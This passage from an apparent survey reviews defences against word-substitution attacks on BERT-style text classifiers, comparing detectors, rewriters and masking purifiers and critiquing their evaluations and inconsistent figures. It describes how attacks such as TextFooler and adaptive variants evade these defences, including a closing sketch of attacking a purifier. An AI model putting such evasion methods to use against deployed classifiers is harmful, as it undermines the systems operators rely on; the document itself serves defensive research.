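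The system produces two such reconstructions of each text. If the classifier gives them different labels, the system flags the text as adversarial, unless the predictions were too uncertain for the disagreement to mean much. Otherwise it returns the more confident of the two predictions.

These were whole-system tests on 1,000 texts per dataset, with no limit on queries or on the number of words changed. The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack.

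| Dataset and attack | Undefended | Full system | Without the flagging step |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, PWWS | 6.7% | 47.6% | 39.1% |
| IMDb, TextFooler | 1.8% | 54.7% | 51.6% |
| IMDb, BERT-Attack | 0.7% | 32.5% | 17.7% |
| AG News, PWWS | 45.1% | 72.4% | 59.4% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 39.0% | 81.0% | 77.0% |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 38.8% | 48.1% | 27.2% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 23.0% | 34.9% | 26.5% |
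| SST-2, TextFooler | 21.8% | 52.6% | 44.9% |
| SST-2, BERT-Attack | 16.1% | 18.5% | 5.2% |

Clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points on IMDb and AG News but by 3.1 on the short texts of SST-2.

The last column is the better measure of correction. When the full system flags a text, it returns "−1" instead of a label, and the attack counts this as a failure and continues. That is a reasonable way to score a detector, but the operator still doesn't know the right label. Without the flagging step, the defended classifier did worse than the undefended one under BERT-Attack on AG News and SST-2.

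Chance may explain part of that. An attack ends at the first wrong label, and each query gives a random defence another chance to produce one. BERT-Attack averaged 458 queries in the AG News case. If the defence mislabels a particular text only once in 200 times, that many similar queries have a 90% chance of producing at least one error. The text that "succeeded" would almost always get the right label if it were sent again. Evaluators should therefore classify each successful text several more times when scoring a random defence. The problem is smaller for defences that vote, since their labels vary less.

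The attacks also had to change many more words to succeed. On IMDb, TextFooler changed 41% of the words in the texts that fooled the full system, up from 19.7% without a defence, and BERT-Attack changed 64%, up from 13.3%. Few readers would accept so heavily altered a text as a version of the original, so the accuracies probably understate how well the system resists attacks that preserve meaning. The number of queries also rose, from 412 to 1,036 for TextFooler and from 374 to 1,973 for BERT-Attack.

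Synonym encoding did much worse in the same experiments than in its original tests. With encoding, BERT kept 12.6% accuracy on IMDb under PWWS and 0.5% under BERT-Attack, whereas the method's inventors had measured 89.3% under PWWS. The later tests allowed unlimited changes and used attacks from a public library with their usual sources of substitute words. The results fit the concern that encoding protects mainly against swaps within its own clusters, though the people who ran the later tests were promoting a rival method.

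Wang, Liu and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that extends PWWS by inserting special markers from BERT's vocabulary, such as the mask marker. The reconstructing model will probably turn these into ordinary words that alter the context. For this test they flagged every disagreement between the two reconstructions, however uncertain the predictions, which strengthens the defence. BERT's accuracy was still lower than under ordinary PWWS, falling from 50.4% to 33.4% on IMDb, from 76.3% to 46.4% on AG News and from 44.1% to 18.7% on SST-2.

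The attack shows that the reconstructing model can itself be attacked, but the texts it produces are far from natural. On IMDb, it modified 84% of the words, and an operator could block the markers by deleting them from incoming texts. Like ordinary PWWS, it also uses the random scores without correcting for their randomness. An attack that averaged the scores would more directly test a system whose answers are meant to mislead, and no simple text filter would stop it.

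## Detectors and correctors trained on attack examples

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained their reconstructing model on texts they had corrupted at random. Other defenders train a model on examples of attackers' changes, usually produced by running real attacks, so that it learns to recognise altered texts or undo the alterations. The model may learn patterns specific to those attacks and fail against others. In published tests, such defences were partly effective against unseen attacks that use synonym lists, and least effective against unseen attacks that take substitutes from a masked language model.

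### Marking and restoring altered words

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes DISP, an early example designed to work with any text classifier without changing it. A discriminator model marks the tokens it classifies as altered. For each marked token, a second model estimates the embedding of the original word from the surrounding words. DISP then replaces the token with the word whose embedding is closest to the estimate, using a graph of similar words to speed up the search.

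Zhou and colleagues trained the discriminator on altered versions of the original training texts, so what it can detect depends on how closely those alterations resemble an attacker's. In *TextDefense*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested DISP against TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word substitutions, and against TextFooler and PWWS, which only substitute words. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial text as more suspicious than a random ordinary one (0.5 is chance). On Amazon product reviews, DISP scored 0.89 for TextBugger, 0.85 for TextFooler and 0.84 for PWWS. On Twitter messages, the scores were 0.79, 0.70 and 0.65. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to TextBugger's misspellings, which are easier to detect than synonyms because they aren't in the vocabulary.

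DISP is also slow, because it adds two language models to the classifier. Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, measured 38.9 milliseconds per text with DISP, compared with 15.7 for BERT alone. On short film reviews, DISP lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 82.0%. Mozes and colleagues had already found that DISP usually restored less accuracy than frequency-guided substitution.

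### Attacking the attacked text

In *The Best Defense is Attack*, Yang and Li (2024) propose Rapid, a system that trains a detector on adversarial texts and then runs its own attack on every flagged text to correct the classifier's prediction.

Yang and Li first run BAE, PWWS and TextFooler on each training text and keep the results, including those of failed attacks. They then train one model to do three things at once, by minimising

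L = L_c + L_d + L_a + λ‖θ‖²

L_c measures the model's errors in classifying unaltered texts, L_d measures its errors in telling altered texts from unaltered ones, and L_a measures its errors in classifying altered texts. The remaining term keeps the model's parameters θ small. Training on L_a amounts to adversarial training, but the model learns it as a separate task to reduce the harm to accuracy on unaltered texts.

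When a new text arrives, Rapid proceeds as follows.

1. The model predicts a label and decides whether the text is adversarial. If not, the label stands.
2. If so, PWWS attacks the text, looking for substitutions that change the predicted label.
3. Rapid produces three such variants and compares the model's internal representations of them. It outputs the label of the variant most similar to the others.

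In the paper's example, an attacker changes "the most intriguing exploration of alienation" to "the most intriguing investigation of alienation", and the classifier mislabels it. Rapid leaves "investigation" in place and changes "intriguing" to "interesting", which restores the correct label. Yang and Li argue that the new substitution reduces the malicious one's influence on the classifier, so the prediction reflects the text's original meaning.

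With two labels, there is a simpler explanation, since changing a wrong label always gives the right one. Rapid's reported repair rates of 98.6% to 99.99% on SST-2 and Amazon reviews therefore mostly show that PWWS nearly always succeeds in changing the label. The results on datasets with more labels are better evidence. Rapid's repair rate was 96% to 97% on AG News, which has four topics, and 92% to 96% on the Yahoo! dataset, which has ten. The masking test by Hauser and colleagues also suggested that a small change is often enough to restore the right label.

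### Rapid against seen and unseen attacks

Yang and Li tested Rapid on the three attacks used to generate its training texts and on four others. Two of those four, a genetic attack and a particle swarm attack, also substitute similar words. DeepWordBug misspells words, and CLARE uses a masked language model to rewrite parts of the text in context. The table gives BERT's results. Clean accuracy was 94.3% on AG News and 91.7% on SST-2.

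| Attack | In training | AG News, before correction | AG News, detected | AG News, restored | SST-2, before correction | SST-2, detected | SST-2, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Yes | 50.5% | 90.3% | 92.1% | 16.2% | 94.0% | 89.7% |
| PWWS | Yes | 32.1% | 90.1% | 92.4% | 23.4% | 94.0% | 89.9% |
| BAE | Yes | 74.8% | 57.6% | 93.6% | 35.2% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| Genetic | No | 26.9% | 76.7% | 92.3% | 18.4% | 89.3% | 87.7% |
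| Particle swarm | No | 14.8% | 68.5% | 90.4% | 8.0% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| DeepWordBug | No | 45.5% | 72.7% | 89.3% | 30.7% | 95.4% | 81.9% |
| CLARE | No | 8.5% | 62.8% | 64.8% | 2.6% | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Rapid brought accuracy to within about two points of clean accuracy against the attacks it was trained on. It did almost as well against the genetic attack, but much worse against CLARE. Across the four datasets, it detected 60% to 65% of CLARE's texts and restored accuracy to between 52% and 65%. Yang and Li attribute this to the detector and suggest adding CLARE's texts to its training. That might not be enough, because the detector was trained on texts from BAE, which like CLARE uses a masked language model, and it still missed more of them on every dataset than it did of texts from either of the other two attacks in its training.

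Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. On AG News, BAE lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, from 94.3% to 74.8%. A text that the detector misses keeps its wrong label, so with a detection rate of 57.6%, Rapid can recover at most 11.2 points and reach 86.0%. The reported figure is 93.6%. For the particle swarm attack, the same calculation gives a maximum of 69.2%, but the reported figure is 90.4%. Either the detection rates or the restored accuracies must cover a different set of texts from the one Yang and Li define. On the Yahoo! dataset, the restored accuracy after the particle swarm attack is 87.8%, well above the clean accuracy of 76.5%, which is almost certainly a mistake. The broad pattern, with much worse results against CLARE than against the other attacks, is more trustworthy than any single number.

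The jointly trained classifier was also more robust before any correction. TextFooler reduced its accuracy on AG News to 50.5% when it was trained with L_a and to 16.1% when it was trained without it. Rapid then raised accuracy to 92.1% with L_a and 87.3% without it, so most of the final accuracy still came from detection and correction.

### What Rapid's tests leave out

The main results come from a static test, in which the attacks ran against the jointly trained classifier alone. An attacker who could query the whole system might search for texts that the classifier mislabels and the detector doesn't flag.

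A second possible weakness is that if a flagged text already has the right label, Rapid's own attack is likely to change it to a wrong one. Yang and Li trained the detector to flag failed attacks as well as successful ones, so an attacker might be able to cause an error just by altering a text enough to trigger the detector. The test set could hardly reveal this, because they replaced each failed attack in it with the original text.

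The same problem affects ordinary texts. The detector flags about 2% of them, and PWWS can change the label of most texts it attacks, so correction could lower clean accuracy by up to about two points. The clean accuracies above don't include that loss, since they match those of an ordinary classifier with no detector. Training for three tasks at once lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points by itself. Correction is also slow. A flagged AG News text took about 1.3 seconds to process, compared with 0.008 seconds for ordinary classification.

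Yang and Li tested Rapid against what they call an adaptive attack, based on expectation over transformation, the averaging method from image research. Restored accuracy fell by no more than about seven points on any dataset. However, averaging is meant to overcome randomness, while Rapid relies mainly on its detector. They also don't say whether the attack could query the detector and the correction. Three of the "original" accuracies in this comparison differ from those in the main results, and one accuracy under the adaptive attack again exceeds clean accuracy.

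Yang and Li also tested Rapid on 100 adversarial texts per dataset that they obtained from ChatGPT. Rapid labeled 61% to 82% of them correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 37% to 59% for voting over random substitutions. It is hard to know how difficult these texts were, because the prompt printed in the paper is for judging whether paragraphs read naturally, not for altering them.

### Learning to reverse an attack

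In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) train a model, ATINTER, to undo the attacker's changes directly. It rewrites each incoming text before an unchanged classifier labels it. ATINTER is built on T5, a language model that turns one text into another, and all its adversarial training texts come from the TextFooler attack.

TextFooler changes a text x one word at a time, producing a series x̂₁, x̂₂, …, x̂ₖ in which only the last version fools the classifier. Gupta and colleagues train the rewriter T to recover the original from every version, and to leave unaltered texts alone:

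T(x̂ᵢ) = x for every i from 1 to k, and T(x) = x

Including the intermediate versions gives the rewriter more training examples and teaches it to reverse word substitutions that lower the correct label's score but don't yet change the predicted label.

ATINTER was tested more strictly than Rapid. Gupta and colleagues set no limit on queries, and the attacks needed more queries with ATINTER in place, so the attacks evidently queried the rewriter and classifier together. The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack without and with the rewriter, counting only texts that the attacks attempted.

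| Attack | In training | SST-2 | Short film reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Yes | 4.8% → 24.0% | 10.7% → 21.1% | 18.2% → 73.0% |
| PWWS | No | 13.4% → 22.9% | 18.7% → 26.4% | 43.2% → 63.9% |
| TextBugger | No | 31.3% → 40.5% | 37.3% → 45.7% | 47.7% → 63.9% |
| DeepWordBug | No | 18.6% → 25.3% | 22.3% → 32.5% | 38.9% → 49.7% |
| BAE | No | 33.9% → 34.2% | 38.4% → 38.6% | 84.8% → 87.3% |

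ATINTER helped most against TextFooler on all three datasets, although on short film reviews it helped almost as much against DeepWordBug. On SST-2, it raised accuracy by 19.2 points against TextFooler, about half that against PWWS, and 0.3 points against BAE. The undefended classifier got only about a third of the BAE-attacked texts right, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because BAE's replacements, which come from BERT, differ too much from TextFooler's. The gains against DeepWordBug are more surprising, because ATINTER had never trained on misspellings. Accuracy on clean text fell by 0.4 points on SST-2 and 0.2 on AG News.

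The rewriter transferred more easily to other classifiers than to other attacks. Gupta and colleagues tested the version trained on attacks against BERT with three other models on SST-2. Under TextFooler, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 25.1% for RoBERTa, from 2.9% to 17.8% for DistilBERT and from 4.2% to 19.0% for ALBERT, with a loss of less than one point on ordinary texts. This suggests that the rewriter learns the patterns in TextFooler's substitutions more than the weaknesses of a particular classifier. A defender could therefore use one rewriter for several classifiers but might need to retrain it when attackers change their method.

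The rewriter trained on SST-2 had mixed results on other datasets. On short film reviews, it did better than the rewriter trained for them (29.3% compared with 21.1%), probably because SST-2 supplied over six times as many training texts. On AG News, it raised accuracy under TextFooler to only 30.8%, compared with 73.0% for the rewriter trained on news.

Larger rewriters also raised accuracy under attack. Averaged over the five attacks on SST-2, it rose from 21.9% with a rewriter of 60 million parameters to 45.9% with one of 3 billion, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Even the standard version, with 220 million parameters, took 95 milliseconds per text, which may be too slow for a busy service.

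None of these tests used an attack designed for the rewriter. Gupta and colleagues expect such an attack to be difficult, because the attacker sees only the classifier's scores and small changes to an input seldom produce controlled changes in the rewritten text. They say they haven't tested this and advise anyone who deploys the system to do so.

Shen and colleagues provide separate evidence that rewriters work better on the attacks used to train them. They trained T5 on 10,000 texts from TextBugger and TextFooler, then flagged a text when rewriting it changed the classifier's confidence enough. On Amazon reviews, the AUC was 0.95 for TextFooler but 0.85 for PWWS, which the rewriter had not seen. Their own detector, which uses the importance of individual words and trains no extra model, scored 0.98 for TextFooler and 0.96 for PWWS, so PWWS wasn't simply harder to detect on this dataset.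 On Twitter messages, both methods scored about 0.1 lower for PWWS than for TextFooler, so the drop there can't be attributed to the rewriter's training.

### Randomising only the flagged texts

Bao and colleagues' defence, ADFAR, combines a detector with random substitution. They add the detector to BERT as a second output and train it on texts generated by TextFooler. Unflagged texts keep the label BERT first gave them. In a flagged text, ADFAR replaces 30% of the words, starting with rare ones, with synonyms chosen at random, favouring common words, and then classifies the text again. On average, ADFAR takes only 15% longer than BERT alone.

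The detector improves accuracy on unattacked texts but lowers it under attack. When Bao and colleagues randomised every short film review, accuracy was 85.0% on unattacked reviews and 72.8% under TextFooler. With the detector, it was 86.6% on unattacked reviews and 66.0% under TextFooler.

ADFAR did about as well against two attacks it hadn't trained on, raising accuracy on short film reviews from 34.2% to 74.2% under PWWS and from 21.3% to 70.4% under the genetic attack. These are fairly easy tests of generalisation, since the genetic attack takes its substitutes from the same counter-fitted embedding as TextFooler. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, BERT with ADFAR was less accurate against BAE than BERT alone on short film reviews (31.4% compared with 38.4%) and AG News (79.7% compared with 84.8%).

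Their results for ADFAR are much lower than those originally reported, even under TextFooler, the attack that generated its training examples. The table lists results for BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler.

| Defence | Tested by | Without defence | With defence | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISP | Bao and colleagues | 39.8% | 70.4% | Probably whole-system |
| DISP | Yang and Li | 16.2% | 37.2% | Static |
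| ADFAR | Bao and colleagues | 39.8% | 73.8% or 75.6% | Probably whole-system |
| ADFAR | Gupta and colleagues | 4.8% | 19.5% | Whole-system |
| ATINTER | Gupta and colleagues | 4.8% | 24.0% | Whole-system |
| Rapid | Yang and Li | 16.2% | 89.7% | Static |

Bao and colleagues don't state which system the attacks queried, but they say the randomness is meant to confuse an attack during its search, which makes sense only if the attack queried the defence. They report two figures for ADFAR, from different experiments.

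Rapid looks nearly four times as good as ATINTER here, but its figure comes from a static test. Papers also differ in which version of an attack they use. TextFooler did far more damage to undefended BERT in the tests by Gupta and colleagues, who used the TextAttack version, than in those by Bao and colleagues, who used the original code. On short film reviews, the undefended results were closer (10.7% and 16.9%), but accuracy with ADFAR was 17.5% in one paper and 66.0% in the other. Gupta and colleagues had a rival method to promote, but such a large gap probably also reflects differences in how the two groups set up the attack or the defence. Rankings that combine results from different papers are therefore of little use.

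### A competition with known attacks

A 2025 competition on detecting machine-generated text shows how well training on attack examples can work when the defender knows every attack in advance. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 detectors from nine teams. The task is different, but one of the organisers' 11 attacks also swaps words for synonyms. Others include misspelling, paraphrasing and replacing letters with lookalike characters. The teams had the code for all 11 attacks and could generate as many training examples as they wanted.

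Each detector's score was the share of machine-written texts it caught while wrongly flagging 5% of human-written ones. The two winning teams, Leidos and Pangram, both scored 97.7% across the attacks, compared with about 99% on unaltered texts.

On average, the entries and the organisers' baselines caught 61.3% of texts altered by synonym swaps. Only texts with lookalike characters (49.2%) and paraphrased texts (60.6%) were caught less often. Dugan and colleagues point out that software can remove extra spaces or restore capital letters, but no simple clean-up step can reverse a synonym swap.

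Individual detectors' results varied widely around the average. The best entries from Leidos and Pangram caught 96% to 99% of the texts with swapped synonyms. Two versions of MOSAIC, which combines the scores of several language models without training on labelled examples, caught only 23% and 29%, although they caught about 70% under most other attacks. The winning teams had trained on the competition's data, so their detectors could learn what its synonym swaps looked like.

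The organisers applied every attack to the texts beforehand, so that result doesn't extend to an attacker who queries the detector and keeps only the swaps that work. Some of the high scores may also come from quirks of the data. For example, the machine-written recipes had numbered steps and the human ones didn't, a clue that swapping synonyms would leave in place. When Dugan and colleagues removed the most obvious of these clues, a RoBERTa detector's score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. They also warn that detectors still do poorly on text from language models and subject areas that weren't in their training data.

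## Correction by language models that have seen no attack examples

The trained defences did worst against attacks unlike those in their training data. A purifier is meant to avoid this problem by using a language model trained on ordinary text. It slightly damages the incoming text, restores it with the language model and classifies the result. The damage should remove some of the attacker's words, and the language model should replace them with more usual ones. The idea comes from image classification, where purifiers add random noise to a picture and then remove it, often with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps.

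Published results for text look strong, but some of the best depend on hiding the classifier's scores from the attacker or on giving the language model the correct label.

### Masking and refilling ten copies

Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, adapted the idea to text.

1. Make ten copies of the incoming text.
2. In each copy, replace randomly chosen words with BERT's mask marker and insert further markers between words.
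3. Let BERT fill every marker from the surrounding words.
4. Classify the ten refilled texts and average the probabilities for each label.

With N copies, x′ᵢ for the i-th masked copy, F_m for the filling model and F_c for the classifier's logits, the output is

p(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ softmax(F_c(F_m(x′ᵢ)))

Image purifiers often restore one picture over many rounds. To save time, Li and colleagues restore each copy only once.

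In the main tests, a single BERT model both fills the masks and classifies the text. It is trained on the two tasks together, with gradient-based adversarial training, which shifts the word vectors in the direction that most increases the model's error. This training uses no word substitutions, but an operator would have to retrain the classifier to use this method.

The attacks queried the whole system. The table gives BERT's accuracy with and without the defence. The number after each attack's name is how many substitutes it could try for each word.

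| Dataset | Clean | TextFooler, 12 | BERT-Attack, 12 | TextFooler, 50 | BERT-Attack, 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.1% → 93.0% | 20.4% → 81.5% | 18.5% → 76.7% | 2.8% → 51.0% | 3.2% → 44.5% |
| AG News | 92.0% → 90.6% | 32.8% → 61.5% | 34.3% → 49.7% | 19.4% → 34.9% | 14.1% → 22.5% |

The original TextFooler allowed 50 candidates per word, so the 81.5% was measured against a weakened attack. Li and colleagues argue that long candidate lists seriously damage a text's meaning. With the full lists, the defence still gained more than 40 points on IMDb, but only 8 to 16 on AG News. Its smallest gain was against BERT-Attack on AG News. BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from BERT, so they tend to fit the context, and BERT may fill the gaps with equally misleading words.

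Adversarial training accounts for part of the benefit. FreeLB++, which uses only a stronger form of this training, kept 45.3% accuracy on IMDb against the full TextFooler attack, less than six points below the purifier.

A smaller test on 100 IMDb reviews, with 12 candidates per word, separates the components.

| System | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94% | 10% | 5% |
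| Ordinary classifier and BERT, one copy | 87% | 20% | 13% |
| Ordinary classifier and BERT, ten copies | 94% | 72% | 60% |
| Jointly trained model, ten copies | 95% | 76% | 67% |
| Joint and adversarial training, ten copies | 93% | 86% | 77% |

Going from one copy to ten made the largest difference. With one copy, clean accuracy fell to 87%, so a single random refill often causes an error even in unattacked text. Averaging makes such errors rarer, so an attack is less likely to find one by chance. Using more than ten copies brought no further gain, and Li and colleagues suspect this is because smoother scores help the attacker tell substitutes apart. An operator who can't retrain the classifier can still get most of the benefit by using ten copies with ordinary models.

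The purifier can correct a prediction without recovering the original wording. In the paper's example, TextFooler heavily altered a positive review, producing phrases such as "knows that oils can not last endless", but the system still rated it positive with 80.1% confidence. Of the four refilled copies printed in the paper, one restored "forever" and "common sense" but changed "powerboards" to "skateboards", and the other three kept most of the attacker's words. All four were rated positive.

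### MaskPure and hidden scores

*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) leaves the classifier unchanged. It makes 11 copies of the input text, masks 30% of the words in each, and fills the masks with a separate BERT model trained further on the dataset's ordinary texts.

They also compare three ways of combining the predictions. In their example with two labels, the first label has probabilities of 0.90, 0.76, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.16 across five copies. Averaging returns 0.726 for that label. Counting votes returns 0.8, because the label has the higher probability in four of the five copies. The "winner-only" method returns 1 for the label with the most votes and 0 for the other.

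The table gives BERT's accuracy on 1,000 AG News items when the attacks queried the whole system. DeepWordBug is the misspelling attack.

| Output | DeepWordBug | TextFooler, 12 | TextFooler, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.1% | 29.5% | 16.5% |
| Average probabilities | 68.9% | 63.9% | 53.5% |
| Vote shares | 79.2% | 76.3% | 69.3% |
| Winner only | 87.8% | 85.8% | 84.0% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 95.6% and 96.3%, compared with 95.9% without the defence. On 100 IMDb reviews, the winner-only version had 64% accuracy against TextFooler with 50 candidates, up from 0.9%.

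For any given set of refilled copies, vote shares and winner-only output give the same label. The difference of almost 15 points between them in the last column therefore comes from what the attacker can see. If deleting a word changes the vote from 9–2 to 7–4, an attacker who sees the vote shares can tell that the word matters. With winner-only output, the attacker sees no change, so TextFooler has little basis for choosing which words to replace.

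Gietz and Kalita compare the 84.0% with the result for a BERT classifier that reveals its scores. An undefended classifier could hide its scores too, so the comparison doesn't show how much purification adds beyond hiding them. An attacker may also use a method that needs only labels, or compute the scores on a local copy of the system. Against such an attacker, the 53.5% and 69.3% are more realistic starting points, and a stronger attack might lower them. Gietz and Kalita acknowledge that voting misleads the search in the usual greedy attacks, and call for attacks that work despite it.

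When both methods average probabilities, MaskPure does better than Li and colleagues' earlier purifier on AG News (53.5% compared with 34.9% against the full TextFooler attack), but the reason is unclear. Gietz and Kalita suggest that when one model is trained both to classify and to fill masks, the two tasks interfere with each other. However, joint training helped in Li and colleagues' tests, and their purifier did better than MaskPure on IMDb against TextFooler with 12 candidates (81.5% compared with 73.0%).

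The contribution of refilling is also uncertain. RanMASK, an earlier defence, trains the classifier on masked texts and votes over masked copies without refilling them. Gietz and Kalita list its accuracy on AG News under the full TextFooler attack as 68.6%, almost the same as the 69.3% for MaskPure with vote shares. On IMDb, however, Li and colleagues report only 23.7% for RanMASK with RoBERTa, compared with 54.3% for their purifier. Refilling has the practical advantage of giving an unchanged classifier complete sentences.

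Gietz and Kalita also claim a certificate, a proof that changing up to a given number of words cannot alter the label. The proof relies on the filling model receiving the same input for the original and attacked texts when the masks cover every changed word. It certifies a text only if, with probability above one half, the masks cover every changed word and the classifier then gives the right label. For one changed word, this probability cannot exceed the masking rate. A certificate therefore requires masking more than half the text, so the proof cannot certify any text at MaskPure's usual rate of 30%. The paper nevertheless reports certificates for one changed word at rates of 10%, 30% and 40%, which can't follow from its formula.

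### Rewriting with the answer in the prompt

In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) replace masking with an instruction to GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Their main prompt contains the attacked sentence, the classifier's wrong label and the correct label. In it, they ask the model to act as a teacher grading a quiz and to write a sentence with the same meaning that will receive the correct label.

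In use, the defender doesn't know the correct label, which is what the defence is supposed to find. The resulting accuracies of 81.3% with BERT on AG News and 73.5% on IMDb therefore show that GPT-3.5 can write a sentence to fit a given label, not that it can correct a prediction.

Moraffah and colleagues tried two other prompts on AG News. The first left out the instruction to fix the misclassification and reached 78%, which they take as a sign that the method also works when the correct label is unknown. The second only asked for a paraphrase and reached 52.7%. The second result is the fairest estimate of the three, because the paraphrase prompt clearly contains nothing but the attacked text.

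Even this figure comes from a static test, but the paper compares its results with Li and colleagues' results from whole-system tests. Back-translation, which also rephrases the whole text, did well in a static test too, but did worse when Wang, Bao and colleagues let attacks query it. Moraffah and colleagues also report the classifier's clean accuracy only without rewriting, so the effect of rewriting on ordinary texts is unknown.

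### When the rewritten text means something else

One of the paper's examples is a Reuters report that US consumer prices fell in July "as a sharp run up in energy costs reversed". TextFooler changed several words, including "reversed" to "quashed". GPT-3.5's rewrite attributes the fall in prices to "a significant increase in energy costs", the opposite of what the report said. The classifier labelled the rewrite business with 99.9% confidence, and this counted as a success in the test. The label is still correct because the topic hasn't changed. If the task were to check the claim or judge its tone, the rewrite could have a different true label from the original.

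Masking and refilling carries the same risk, because the BAE attack finds its substitutes in much the same way. A purifier doesn't search for harmful replacements as BAE does, and averaging over ten copies limits the effect of one bad refill. The small losses in clean accuracy suggest that bad refills seldom cause errors on news items and long reviews. But neither Li and colleagues nor Gietz and Kalita tested short reviews, where a single word can decide the sentiment. The refilling system of Wang, Liu and colleagues lost more clean accuracy on the short extracts in SST-2 than on IMDb or AG News.

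### Detectors that leave the label wrong

Two recent methods use similar models but only raise an alarm. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (April 2025) starts with a detector that masks one word at a time. RoBERTa proposes three words for each gap, and the classifier labels every resulting text. For a text of n words, the score is

S(x) = (number of refilled texts whose label differs from that of x) / 3n

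The detector flags texts that score above a threshold. Ordinary texts mostly score near zero because their labels rarely change. With BERT on AG News, its F1 was 98.5% for TextFooler, 96.1% for PWWS and 94.0% for DeepWordBug. Adversarial texts made up half of each test set.

A second version reduces computation by masking only the 30% of words with the largest gradients, which measure how strongly each word affects the classifier's error. F1 fell by no more than half a point in most of the 48 combinations tested. Computing gradients requires access to the classifier's parameters, so this version can't protect a classifier that the operator rents as an online service.

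*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs no attack examples because it uses ELECTRA, a language model already trained to recognise replaced words, without further training. During ELECTRA's training, a smaller model filled masked positions with plausible words, and ELECTRA learned to tell which words were original.

1. ELECTRA gives each token a probability of having been replaced.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious tokens.
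3. The classifier labels the text before and after masking.
4. If its confidence in the first label changes by more than about 0.3, RTD-Guard flags the text.

The table gives the share of adversarial texts detected when the detector wrongly flags 10% of ordinary texts. "Strict TextFooler" is the version by Morris and colleagues, who did not design it to evade this detector.

| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Strict TextFooler |
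|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |
| IMDb | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Yelp | 99.1% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 100% |

The results for BAE stand out because frequency-guided substitution caught only 62% to 65% of BAE's texts on the same data. ELECTRA's training may explain the difference, since it learned to recognise replacement words generated by a masked language model, and BAE also generates its substitutes with one.

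Masking can also restore the right label. In one sports item, TextFooler had replaced 11 words and changed the label to science and technology. RTD-Guard masked tokens from five of the substitutes, and the classifier labeled the item as sports again with 98% confidence, although the other six substitutes remained. An operator could therefore try using the label of the masked text as a correction. Zhu and colleagues give examples of this but don't report restored accuracy.

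These methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The table gives the number of model runs for a 40-word text, about the length of an AG News item.

| Method | Result | Model runs | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Label | 10 refills, 10 classifications | Whole-system |
| MaskPure | Label | 11 refills, 11 classifications | Whole-system |
| GPT-3.5 rewriting | Label | 1 rewrite, 1 classification | Static |
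| Masking every word | Alarm | 40 refills, 121 classifications | Static |
| Gradient-guided masking | Alarm | 12 refills, 37 classifications, 1 gradient calculation | Static |
| RTD-Guard | Alarm | 1 ELECTRA run, 2 classifications | Static |

RTD-Guard took 35.3 seconds to process 2,444 news items, or about 14 milliseconds each, compared with 4 milliseconds for the classifier alone. A GPT-3.5 rewrite counts as one run here, but it uses a far larger model than the other methods do.

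### Settings chosen with attacks in view

The papers present these methods as needing no knowledge of the attack. The models did learn without such knowledge, except in the case of the GPT-3.5 prompt that contains the correct label. But researchers often choose settings such as the masking rate, the number of copies and the alarm threshold by looking at results under attack.

The gradient-guided detector depends most clearly on attack examples. Its threshold is the value that gives the highest F1 on a collection that includes adversarial texts. The researchers also studied the same four attacks used in the final tests before deciding that 30% of the words would be enough. A defender facing a new attack couldn't choose these values in the same way.

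Li and colleagues varied the number of copies under TextFooler and BERT-Attack. Gietz and Kalita don't detail how they chose their settings, including the 30% masking rate, and they report results for all three output methods on the test data. Zhu and colleagues set their alarm threshold on validation data without saying whether the data included attacks. The detection rates above don't depend on that threshold, though, because a defender can set a 10% false-alarm limit using only ordinary texts.

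Choosing a few settings gives a method much less information about an attack than training on thousands of attack examples does. MaskPure used the same masking rate and number of copies against synonym and misspelling attacks, and on AG News it raised accuracy by at least 50 points against both. This supports the claim that methods without such training generalise better than defences that have it, but it isn't evidence of how well they work when the attacker knows the method.

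### The missing adaptive attack

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, June 2026) surveys attacks and defences based on diffusion models. It lists four defences: the purifier by Li and colleagues, MaskPure, DiffuseDef and CoDefend. DiffuseDef adds noise to the vectors inside a text classifier and removes it in several steps, while CoDefend protects models that process both images and text. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published adaptive diffusion-based attack that had broken any of the four.

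Researchers have attacked image purifiers by tracing the classifier's error back through the purification steps, but the survey found no comparable attack on these four text defences. The survey treats this as a missing test, not as evidence that the defences are robust.

The survey could have missed adaptive attacks because its search ended in May 2026 and covered only work in which diffusion plays a central part. Alotaibi and Ahmed also say that Li and colleagues tested the DeepWordBug attack and used the Yelp and SST-2 datasets, but none of these appears in Li and colleagues' paper, so the catalogue's details are worth checking.

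An attacker could adapt to a text purifier without using a diffusion model. BERT is public, so an attacker with a copy of the classifier could use BERT to refill each candidate text many times, average the classifier's scores and keep the substitutions that still mislead the classifier.

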